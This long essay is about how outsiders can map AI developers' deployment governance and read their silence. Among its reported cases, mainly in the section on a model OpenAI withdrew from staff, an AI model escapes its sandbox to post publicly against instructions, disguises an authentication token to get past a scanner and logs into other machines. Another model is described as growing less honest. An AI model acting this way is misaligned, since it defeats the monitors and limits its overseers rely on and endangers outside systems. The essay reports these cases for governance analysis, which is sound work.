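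In a table of model updates compiled from public sources, the column for who gave final approval would probably be nearly empty. Court exhibits are the most likely source of names, but those from a lawsuit about a company's ownership may not mention its model updates.

The framework revision in this period is easier to trace, because anyone can compare the new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025, with the old one. OpenAI may now adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The comparison shows what changed, but not who proposed or opposed it.

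This method is weaker than the permit study in one respect. The Washington police kept their list independently of the newspapers, whereas a developer decides which of its releases the public hears about. Models that the company dropped or used only internally never get onto the list, so it probably understates the share of the company's decisions that left no trace.

Mappers can look for hints of the missing models, such as gaps in version numbers, but these are easy to misread. OpenAI went straight from o1 to o3 and said it skipped the name "o2" out of respect for the phone company O2, but to an outsider the gap could look like evidence of a cancelled model.

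## Why internal deployment decisions are almost invisible

A list of releases omits models that only a developer's staff use. It also omits the weeks or months in which staff used a released model before customers could. During that time someone decides who may use the model, for what work and under which restrictions, but outsiders seldom learn that there were decisions to make.

### From a trained model to a launch

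A new model tends to spread through a company in stages. In its survey of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute separates development access, where only specific teams test the model or develop it further, from broad deployment, where the model is available to many teams for normal use. A developer can also use the model for its own research, for example to write code, run experiments or monitor other models. This can start while access is still limited.

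| Stage | The decision | What outsiders could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited team access | Who may try the model, and which safeguards they may switch off | Nothing |
| Broad staff use | Whether to wait for the safety tests, and who can withdraw access | Perhaps an employee's post or a leak |
| Use in research and code | What the model may do without asking, such as run programs, use passwords or reach the internet | Damage to somebody else's systems |
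| Release | Whether to offer it to customers, and when | An announcement, a price, documentation and the product itself |

Companies can pass through these stages without consciously deciding to. In a hypothetical example, 20 researchers get a new model and find it useful, so a manager adds a neighbouring team, then another. After a month, 600 people are using it. Broad deployment has begun, but nobody set a date for it or asked whether the safety tests were finished.

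A company can't release a product quietly, because customers need a name, a price and instructions. It usually publishes a model card or system card around the same time, and California requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. When a company uses a model only internally, there are no customers and no launch date, and the company isn't expected to publish a model card. Employees who know about the model must keep it confidential. Outside researchers can't test it and may not know it exists.

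Some employees also use versions that the public never gets. Transformer explains that people who evaluate models often work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safeguards of the released product. Even a thorough system card for the public version may therefore describe a safer model than the one some staff were using.

### The first warnings

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argued that if a company finishes testing a powerful AI model just before launch, after months of internal use, the tests come too late to prevent harm during those months. Crash tests before sale suit cars because the main danger is to the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public before anyone buys it. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals its developers didn't intend, perhaps even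 during training. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the least.

METR also pointed out that some decisions are easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a model from customers or staff, which ends the risks from their use. But once it has trained the model, thieves can steal the weights even if nobody is using them. On this argument, the approval to start training is one of the most important, and it comes before every stage in the table.

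Three months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written for the evaluation group Apollo Research, gave the subject its first long treatment. The paper expected internal deployment to grow. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, its developer may gain more by using it to build the next model than by selling it. Selling it would also show competitors what it can do. The paper therefore suggested that some systems might only ever be used inside the company.

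They had very little evidence about what companies were doing. They considered it plausible that developers were using their best systems with minimal scrutiny, but noted that no public evidence pointed either way. They found that the law was less of an obstacle than it might seem, because in most of the 20 or more legal texts they examined, "deploy" could be read to include internal use.

Stix and colleagues recommended that each developer set up a board and a technical team to oversee internal deployment, and write a system card before staff start using a model. But they proposed sharing this information only with selected people, such as cleared employees and government agencies. A company could adopt all their recommendations and become much better at controlling its models, but a public map would hardly change.

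Internal use has since grown a lot. Stix and colleagues cited a report that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. By July 2026, according to Transformer, Anthropic had said that AI wrote over 80% of its own code. OpenAI had disclosed a hundredfold increase, over six months, in the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code. These are the companies' own numbers. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models also showed that an unreleased model can harm outsiders.

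Public information has grown much more slowly. There are now a few survey answers, some passages in safety frameworks, a confidential reporting system in California and one detailed account of a model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff.

### Three survey questions

For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment, how much testing they require before such deployment, and which safeguards they then use. Five companies returned the survey, but the published table for this part has answers from only three of them.

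| Developer | Outside tests | Testing required for broad internal use | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | After broad internal use | "Other", with a description of its concerns about cyber capabilities | Monitoring of internal coding agents |
| Meta | Before broad internal use | Blank | Blank |
| Z.ai | Blank (it commissioned no outside tests) | Formal rules, less strict than for external deployment | Misuse filters, logs kept for at least 30 days, analysis of all interactions, live monitoring |
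| Anthropic | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Google DeepMind | Blank | Blank | Blank |

OpenAI answered the question, although it could have left it blank as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did. It said that many of its teams were already making normal use of GPT-5.5, its flagship model at the time, before organisations including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had finished testing it.

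The question was only about outside tests, so OpenAI may have run its own tests of GPT-5.5 much earlier, before staff used it. The institute's report therefore goes too far when it concludes that the period of internal use was "largely unassessed". It also calls OpenAI the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal deployment, which Meta's answer contradicts.

The survey table contains errors. For a different question, OpenAI's column has an answer about Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is Google's model. Anthropic's column is blank for the question on safeguards, but elsewhere in the report the institute quotes Anthropic's answer, which described a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depends on the product, the type of harm and the use. A blank cell therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the company gave no answer. The answers from OpenAI and Meta about timing are safer to use,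 because the institute's staff repeated both in the sheets that reviewers graded.

### What the blanks did to the grades

The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment "before broad internal use rather than after". It could criticize OpenAI's practice because OpenAI had disclosed it in its answer. The institute gave no such advice to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose answers were blank and whose practice may be the same, worse or better.

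The grades show no obvious penalty for either choice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all got a C+ in Risk Assessment, the domain that includes outside testing. The institute named OpenAI the leader in that domain, presumably because its wide range of tests outweighed their late timing.

The index's Existential Safety domain also has an indicator called "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions". Reviewers are supposed to look for concrete plans to detect and stop a misbehaving model during internal use, with technical details and capability thresholds. General statements don't count. The staff found no public plan for xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

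Z.ai had no public plan either, but it reported four safeguards in the survey. It got an F in the domain, as did DeepSeek. Google DeepMind left all three internal deployment questions blank and got a D. These grades alone don't show how much the answers counted, because the domain has three other indicators, including published safety research, where the institute counted 40 items for Google DeepMind and none for Z.ai. But according to the institute, the top three companies scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. If that's right, the answers about internal deployment probably made little difference to anyone's grade.

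### Promises about internal use

The same grading sheet lists companies' public promises. OpenAI's has the most specific trigger. If a model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment in place for large-scale internal deployment. Its examples include an AI monitor of the model's actions, human approval for some actions, and a log that nobody can edit. OpenAI has also described a system that reviews the full history of its internal coding agents' sessions, including their written reasoning.

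Anthropic has promised to work towards an "eyes on everything" state in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for problems. It presents some stricter controls, such as enforcing usage rules against employees up to the chief executive, only as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic acknowledges that any such plan has a weakness, because its models will do much of the research behind its risk assessments and a model capable of deception could corrupt that research. The index's reviewers credited Anthropic's framework with providing for external review of its risk reports.

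Google DeepMind has promised that if a model reaches a certain level of stealth and situational awareness, the company will consider the risk from high-risk internal uses and add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. Meta has promised to regularly assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and to give authorities a summary "as appropriate".

A mapper can draw part of the control structure from these promises, which give some of the triggers and controls, but the person who gives the order is harder to identify. The institute reports that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executive approval. The promises also provide no evidence about individual decisions, such as when a model's use became large-scale or whether anyone asked for a delay.

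A mapper also can't count on the authorities to hear about a dangerous model that stays inside the company. The institute asked companies whether they have a written policy of notifying an outside authority when a model exceeds their own limit for unacceptable risk, even if they won't release it. OpenAI said it had no such policy. Google DeepMind said it aims to share relevant information with governments when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

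### The model OpenAI withdrew from its staff

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, is the fullest public account of an internal deployment decision so far. It describes how a limited group of staff used, under monitoring, a general-purpose model that can work on one problem for very long periods. The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests hadn't anticipated, so OpenAI paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, and restored limited access.

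In one case, staff had the model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which said to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox (a restricted computing environment) was supposed to block outside access, but after about an hour the model found a weakness and posted its work.

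In the other case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. The model wrote openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

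Outsiders learned about nearly all of this at once, long after it happened:

| Date | Event | What outsiders knew at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By about 11 May | The model posts its work on GitHub | A contest entry had appeared |
| About 20 May | OpenAI announces that the model has disproved a mathematical conjecture | OpenAI had a powerful unreleased model |
| Not disclosed | OpenAI pauses access | Nothing |
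| "Several weeks" before 20 July | OpenAI starts to restore limited access | Nothing |
| 20 July | OpenAI publishes its account | Most of the above, without the missing dates |

Transformer calculated that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub case at least ten weeks after it happened. If so, the model had already escaped its sandbox when OpenAI announced the model's mathematical success. The reporting lag, the time between an event and its first public disclosure, was long enough for OpenAI to stop using the model, repair it and start using it again.

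The GitHub entry was public before the explanation was. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had seen it, and six later record entries cited it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one of those six during an evaluation by another company. For weeks, readers could see a direct trace of a containment failure, but it looked like a clever way to train a small model, so the event did not pass the recognition filter.

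OpenAI's account explains the repairs well. Staff built new tests from the failures they had seen, and trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks. They also added a monitor that can pause a session and that follows the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. To check the new safeguards, they replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

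That judgment is hard to assess from outside, because OpenAI gave no counts and did the grading itself. One of its examples of low severity was a model that, without a good reason, logged into other machines under its user's account, then tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. Another was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop, if it hadn't timed out. Someone at another company might have rated these incidents as serious.

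OpenAI didn't name the model, give the dates of the pause or say how many people had been using it. The biggest gaps concern governance. As in its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI used "we" for whoever made the decisions. It isn't clear who could have refused to restore access, or whether the board knew.

Even so, this is better evidence of working controls than most published policies. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this slowed its own progress. An organisation that never lets safety interfere with research wouldn't have done that. But a mapper doesn't know how many other internal models caused similar concern and stayed in use. The account also appeared four days after Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems and a day before OpenAI accepted responsibility for it, so outside pressure may have affected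 its timing.

In September, chief executive Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents and wrote that it was prioritising them by severity, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). That order is sensible for protecting the public, but it means the published cases will tend to be worse than those still waiting, so anyone who averages them will probably overestimate the severity of a typical incident.

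### A cancelled release and continued use

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra became public much faster. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to go beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for such reasons.

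Cancelling a release doesn't settle whether staff may use the model. Jain told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but that it has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. She didn't say the bar for internal use is lower. Z.ai did say in the survey that its own rules are less strict for internal use. There can be legitimate reasons for this, since employees can watch a model more closely than millions of customers can. A mapper should record release and internal use as separate decisions and leave the second blank unless there is evidence for it.

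Mint also reported that many of the publicly known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that it never planned to release. This might mean that such models are more dangerous. But the public hears about them mostly when something goes wrong, because there is no launch to reveal their existence. Suppose a company has 50 internal models and three of them get into outside systems. The public will know of three internal models, all of which misbehaved. (These figures are invented.)

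### What California finds out

California's SB 53, the only American state law on frontier AI already in effect, covers internal use in two ways. A large developer's published framework has to explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models. The company also has to review whether its safeguards are adequate when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". So if a developer says its staff use an unreleased model extensively, mappers can infer that someone there should have done that review, even if no outsider ever sees it.

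Transformer points out that the law sets no minimum standard for the contents. A company must describe its approach, but the approach can be poor.

Second, the largest developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made these summaries public, but legislators dropped that requirement after fierce opposition from companies.

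The statute, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces, blocks most of the usual ways to get such documents. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries of internal risk are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which journalists and researchers normally use to request state documents, as are companies' reports of critical safety incidents and employees' whistleblowing reports. The Attorney General and the office may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries.

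From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The statute doesn't require this report to include anything about the internal-use assessments. The office could still publish how many incidents were associated with internal use, because every incident report has to state whether the incident was, but nothing obliges the office to do so.

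A low incident count in that report would be poor evidence of safety. If even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold, as the lawyer Mackenzie Arnold thought, an unauthorised contest entry on GitHub surely would too. The report might therefore list no internal-use incidents for a year even if developers had dozens that year.

State officials learn more than the public, but it isn't clear how much they can do with what they learn. According to Transformer, a single AI Science Advisor reviews the filings, and the governor can't legally compel a company to act on them. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said "there's no way to know from the outside" how good the reports are.

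New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same wording about internal use. Its regulator will be able to issue rules that could in theory specify what companies must report. Illinois's audits, which start in 2028 at the earliest, may be more useful to mappers. If a company's framework has a rule about internal use, an audit could give the public its first regular evidence of whether the company follows it.

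### Outside evaluators with longer access

An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company for months and can see its unreleased models, could observe decisions that normal testing doesn't reveal. Most outside evaluators today arrive shortly before a launch. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they gave anyone before release was between two and three weeks. Evaluators can test a model's abilities in that time, but they probably can't learn how its use spread through the company.

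METR has started something closer to the embedded model. OpenAI told the institute that METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because of limited capacity and partly because METR and OpenAI were already running a broader pilot. In the pilot, METR assesses the risks of automated AI research and loss of control on a regular schedule, so its assessments can include models that OpenAI never launches.

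How much the public learns depends on the evaluator's right to publish. Under OpenAI's agreements, pre-release results are confidential unless the company approves publication, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of evaluators' findings. Anthropic lets evaluators publish after it reviews and possibly redacts the text. Some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private. These terms don't necessarily distort the results. In one case, METR published its work after OpenAI's review and stated that the resulting changes hadn't affected its conclusions.

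An embedded evaluator under the same terms could still help the company by giving feedback to executives and directors, who might otherwise hear only from the team that wants to use the model. But it would add little to the public map if it couldn't publish its disagreements. For a mapper, the most useful contract clause would let the evaluator announce that the company had refused access to a model or ignored a warning, because otherwise the public couldn't tell whether a silent evaluator was satisfied or had been silenced by the company.

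### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private. METR, which argues for more openness, concedes that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection against theft. A published risk assessment might describe which attacks the company's monitors miss, and future models could learn from it as easily as human attackers could. If competitors knew when staff began using a new model, they would also know how far ahead the company is.

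Confidential reports may also be franker, as evidence from English hospitals weakly suggests. A company lawyer will surely cut more from a document that journalists can read than from one that only a single state official will see. Outsiders cannot judge whether California's summaries are frank, because they cannot read them. A frank report also does more good if its reader can ask questions and demand changes, but California's adviser has little power to demand anything.

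These arguments are much stronger for some facts than for others. To map a control structure, an analyst mainly needs to know the role of the person who approved broad internal use, whether the required tests were complete, and whether anyone with authority objected. This information wouldn't help anyone steal the model. OpenAI's July account included the trick its model used to get past a scanner, which is more sensitive than the job title of whoever ordered the pause, so security can't explain why the company published the trick but left out the job title. The company might have left it out because a named decision-maker is easier to blame in a lawsuit, or simply out of habit.

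METR proposes a middle course between full secrecy and full disclosure. Developers would publish how they make decisions about scaling up and internal use, and would disclose dangerous capabilities responsibly, though not necessarily immediately. A delay would address much of the worry about competitors, because the date internal use began matters less to them once the model is on sale. But delayed disclosure would be less useful to anyone hoping to influence the decision. With a six-month delay, for example, outsiders would learn who had approved a model for internal use when staff might already be working with its successor.

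## How to read and record a developer's silence

Suppose a developer has not yet published anything about whether its safety team can postpone a launch. The team might have no such power, or it might use the power every month without anyone mentioning it in public. A mapper who records a zero assumes that the power doesn't exist. Whether that is a reasonable guess depends mostly on how many of the developers that do give their safety teams this power would have disclosed it.

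### When silence means the worst

The argument for assuming the worst comes from economics: better sellers keep disclosing until only the worst are silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, shows that this reasoning holds even for a single seller, using the example of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but can't lie. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because if it held even three apples, the seller could have said "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, a buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

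The same thing happens with several sellers. Suppose five developers have governance worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 points. Readers know these five values but not which developer has which, and they believe whatever a developer discloses. (The figures are invented.)

| Still silent | What readers assume about each | Best silent developer | Its gain from disclosing for free | Its gain if disclosing costs 25 |
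| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 15 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 5 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 | −5 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 | 10 | −15 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | −25 |

The best of the five developers gains 40 points by proving that it scores 100, because readers would otherwise assume the average of 60. The other four average 50, so the next best gains 30 points by doing the same. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down the table until only the last developer is silent, and readers can then infer its exact score.

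Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

The argument also applies to vague wording. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. A reader who followed Grossman would conclude that the group doesn't see every case, because otherwise OpenAI would have written "are reviewed". That is a much harsher reading than "we can't tell", and it is only as good as the assumptions behind it. (Company lawyers also just like the word "may".)

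### What stops the unravelling

First, disclosure has to be free. Zhu's lecture slides, *Verrecchia (1983)*, summarise the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia's finding that when disclosure is costly, a manager discloses information only if it is good enough to pass some threshold. In the example in the table's last column, disclosing costs a developer 25 points. Those worth 100 and 80 still disclose, but the one worth 60 would lose 5 points by disclosing, so it stays silent and the process stops with three silent developers instead of one. At a cost of 15, the developer worth 60 would disclose too. Zhu notes that the cost may fall over time, which could explain some late disclosures.

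An AI developer stands to lose a lot by disclosing some facts, such as the gaps in its monitoring, and little by disclosing others, such as the job title of whoever approves a launch. But it may also gain very little from disclosure. Grossman's seller loses money by staying silent because buyers then pay less for the box. Probably few of an AI developer's customers would pay more on learning that a committee can stop a launch. If the gain is close to nothing, the cost of a few hours of a lawyer's time may be enough to keep a well-run company silent. The large gains from disclosure in the table may therefore not exist.

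Readers must also know that the company has the information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect the company's earnings. In the better-known one, outsiders can't tell a manager who is hiding something from one who has nothing to report. Suppose that half the developers at each level in the table have never assessed their own governance, and that disclosure is free. Those developers stay silent whatever they are worth, and their average is 60. Readers then assume that any silent developer is worth about 51, so one that knows it is worth 40 gains 11 points by staying silent.

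Silence about a control structure's design is more suspicious than silence about its operation, because the developer is more likely to know the design. An AI developer surely knows whether its rules let the board stop a launch, but it may not know how many waivers its managers granted last year, because perhaps nobody counted. According to its contractor, Google learned of its models' three intrusions in May only at the end of July, so its silence in June was not evidence of concealment. A direct question reduces this difference somewhat, since a company that doesn't know the answer can look it up.

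Verification is a bigger problem. Grossman points out that anyone can check which medical school a doctor names, but not his claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Much of what developers write about governance can't be checked either, such as Anthropic's description of its safeguards for internal use as a "nuanced rigorous approach". In Grossman's account, sellers who can't prove quality offer warranties against something buyers can observe, like a car breaking down. A developer could similarly promise to announce, within a week, any launch that went ahead over its safety team's objection, but outsiders would still have trouble finding out whether it had kept that promise.

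Milgrom's proof makes an even stronger assumption, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no reader of a system card can do. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports his most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst fact reported. Of these models, this may be the closest to a long system card. If a company chooses its ten best controls for a summary, the omission of another control suggests that it is less impressive than those ten, but it may well exist.

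Finally, readers have to draw the inference, and many don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. The sender could stay silent but couldn't lie. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. A receiver who had worked through the apple argument would take silence to mean a 1.

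Senders showed good numbers and hid bad ones. The players also stated what they expected of each other. The senders' expectations were accurate on average, and how much a sender hid depended strongly on them. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of hidden numbers unless they got repeated feedback.

People who read maps of AI governance may never find out what a blank was hiding, so they get very little feedback on how they interpreted it. A developer can therefore expect some readers to interpret its silence generously, which gives middling companies a reason to stay quiet. Other readers judge silence too harshly. A grader who turns "Not Mentioned" into an F is applying the full unravelling argument to companies that mostly don't meet its conditions.

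### How far a blank should move an estimate

Silence is still informative when unravelling is only partial, and Bayes' theorem shows how informative. Suppose 100 of 200 developers have a given control, and none claims a control it lacks. If 80% of those with the control disclose it, the other 20 stay silent, along with the 100 that lack it. A silent developer then has a 20 in 120 chance of having the control, or about 0.17. If only 20% disclose it, 80 of those with the control stay silent and the chance is 80 in 180, or about 0.44.

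In general, let *p* be the chance that the control exists before anyone looks, and *d* the chance that a developer with the control discloses it. After silence, the chance is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

| Chance before looking | After silence, if 80% disclose | If 50% disclose | If 20% disclose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

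The top row shows a case where nearly every company has some control, such as a person who signs off on launches. A company that doesn't mention the control is still more likely than not to have it, even in an industry where companies usually disclose such controls.

A common complication is that the mapper may have missed the disclosure, so a blank from a less thorough search is weaker evidence that the control is absent. If 80% of developers with the control disclose it but the mapper finds only half of what developers publish, the formula should use a rate of 40%, and an estimate of 0.5 that a developer has the control should fall only to 0.38.

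Companies also sometimes admit to lacking a control, as OpenAI did when the Future of Life Institute asked about notifying outside authorities. If developers without a control admit it as often as developers with the control disclose it, silence doesn't change the estimated chance that a developer has it. For secret security measures, silence could even raise that chance slightly. If 20% of the developers with such a measure revealed it and 30% of those without it said so, silence would raise the chance from 0.50 to 0.53.

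### Where the disclosure rate could come from

Nobody has measured *d*, the share of existing controls that developers publish, for frontier developers. Measuring it requires a list of controls from sources other than the companies' own publications, so that the mapper can count how many of them the companies also published. If the mapper knows about the controls only because the companies published them, the result will always be 100%.

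The institute's survey provides a very small example. Z.ai reported four safeguards for internal use in the survey but had no public plan, so its rate of unprompted disclosure for those safeguards was zero out of four. One company's self-report is too little evidence to justify using 0% in the formula, but it does suggest that a developer's silence can be a poor sign that a safeguard is absent when nobody has asked about it.

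Better lists would come from documents that a company has to produce. Researchers could check whether the company had already published each control revealed in a share-sale filing, a court exhibit or one of Illinois's future audits. They would need to do this separately for different kinds of controls, because a company might be willing to name a board committee but not the person who can switch off a monitor.

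### A measurement from company filings

The closest thing to a measurement concerns risks instead of controls. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) checked whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important.

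The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI risk into the same 24 risk types. For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed an annual report beforehand and another report afterwards, so the researchers could check whether it had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, in its next report, or never.

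In 950 of the 1,901 cases (50%), the type of risk was missing both before and after. In 845 it was present both times, in 99 it appeared only afterwards, and in 7 the company dropped it. Companies reported just 33 of the incidents.

In one of the missing cases, changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, hadn't disclosed that type of risk in its previous filing and didn't add it in the next one. The same month, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet disclosed in both filings.

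The 50% figure depends on how finely the researchers divide risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, 42% of incidents are missing. If any mention of harm from AI counts as a match, the figure falls to 26%. Requiring a match on the details of each incident would raise it above 50%.

Differences in disclosure between types of incident matter more than the average when interpreting a developer's silence. Companies had already disclosed the relevant risk in 62% of incidents involving system failures, such as false information or security holes, but in only 1% of those involving harm to society at large, such as disinformation or the concentration of power. The gap also appears within single companies, so differences in how much each company discloses overall don't fully explain it. Alphabet, for example, had disclosed the risk for 66% of its system failures and none of its social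 harms.

As a rough exercise, I applied the formula to those rates with a starting estimate of 0.5. Silence about system failures lowers the chance that a company has that risk to 0.28, while silence about social harms leaves the chance at 0.50. A mapper who used one disclosure rate for both would get at least one of them badly wrong. The 0.28 is probably too low, because some companies warn of risks whether or not they have them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which cybersecurity warnings became less closely linked to later breaches after regulators issued guidance in 2011 and companies started including the warnings regardless of their risk. If 30% of companies without the risk warned about it, the 0.28 would rise to 0.35.

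Rates also differ between companies and change quickly. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, while Amazon had done so before 8 of its 150 (about 5%). Across all companies, the share of incidents missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, so a rate from a few years ago would be of little use.

The study has nothing on the developers that mappers care about most, because private companies don't make these filings. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, and Anthropic also has many. All told, 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involve no registered company. (If Anthropic's share sale goes ahead, it will have to file regular reports, and a later edition could include it.)

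The study also can't establish why a risk is missing, because only the disclosures are visible, not the costs. An incident might have cost the company nothing, leaving no financial risk to disclose, or the company might have left out a cost it did bear. Allmendinger and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because companies disclose privacy and discrimination risks, where victims can sue, far more often than risks to society at large, where hardly anyone can. They also note that one misleading image in Google Search may be too small to matter to a company of Alphabet's size. They therefore treat a missing risk as an absence of disclosure, not a violation, and I think governance maps should do the same.

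### Five codes

A mapper can't follow that rule in a spreadsheet with "yes", "no" and empty cells, because an empty cell might mean that they searched for a week or that they forgot. Five codes are enough to distinguish the cases.

| Code | When to use it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shown present | Evidence establishes that the control exists | Anthropic's filing states that its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board |
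| Shown absent | Evidence establishes that it doesn't exist | OpenAI said it had no written policy of notifying an outside authority about a model that exceeds its risk limit |
| Contradictory | Credible sources disagree | Sam Altman's reported statement about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review, and the top lawyer's reply |
| No public evidence | The mapper finished the search and found nothing | The Future of Life Institute's staff found no public plan from Mistral for monitoring internal use |
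| Not searched | Nobody has finished the search | A court file that the mapper hasn't opened |

"Shown absent" always requires positive evidence. If a long search finds nothing, the mapper should keep the entry as "no public evidence" and record how long the search was. Vague statements should be split into separate claims. OpenAI's phrase "may be reviewed" is evidence that the advisory group can review a determination, but not that it reviews *every* determination, so the mapper has to keep looking for evidence on the second claim.

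The search should follow a protocol that the mapper writes down before starting and uses for every developer. It sets the exact question, the sources and their order, the search terms (a power to "halt" a launch might appear as "block", "veto" or "withhold approval"), the languages, the cut-off date and when to stop searching. Without a protocol, a mapper might spend an afternoon on OpenAI and ten minutes on Mistral, then publish a table in which Mistral has more blanks only because its search was shorter.

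Allmendinger and colleagues' procedure is a good example to follow for the coding. They wrote the codebook first and required a quotation and an explanation for every label on an incident. A second language model independently coded a sample, and a human checked 100 incidents. The human and the main model agreed with a kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. To determine what a company had disclosed on a given date, they always used its latest annual filing plus any quarterly filings since. For a governance map, the equivalent is the version of the safety framework in force on that date.

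Each entry then needs a date and a source type, such as company statement, regulatory filing, court exhibit, press report or outside assessment. Dates matter most for blank entries, because the developer may later publish the missing information. An entry recording that GPT-4o had no published system card would have been correct at launch but wrong three months later.

A blank should count as zero only if the law required the company to publish the information. If a large developer's framework omits the account of internal-use risk that California's SB 53 requires, a zero for compliance is fair. The company might still manage the risk well in private, so its actual practice stays blank. But a mapper who can't find the confidential summaries that a developer sends to the state has learned nothing about whether the developer wrote them.

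### One entry: who can stop Google DeepMind

In its recommendations to Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute says it is "unclear" which internal body can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. It asks the company to establish clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and independent audits. Recording that uncertainty on a map as "no such body" would be a mistake.

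Before anyone searches for the answer, the question needs narrowing to whether a standing body that reviews deployments can stop one without an executive's agreement. A committee of executives wouldn't qualify, even if it could outvote the one who wanted to launch. A broader question would also count a board's general authority over a company's business. Alphabet's directors, for example, could presumably order its AI unit to stop something. The answer would then be yes for almost every company, which would tell us very little.

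| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Can a standing body that reviews deployments halt one without an executive's agreement? |
| Code | Not searched |
| Evidence so far | The Future of Life Institute calls it unclear |
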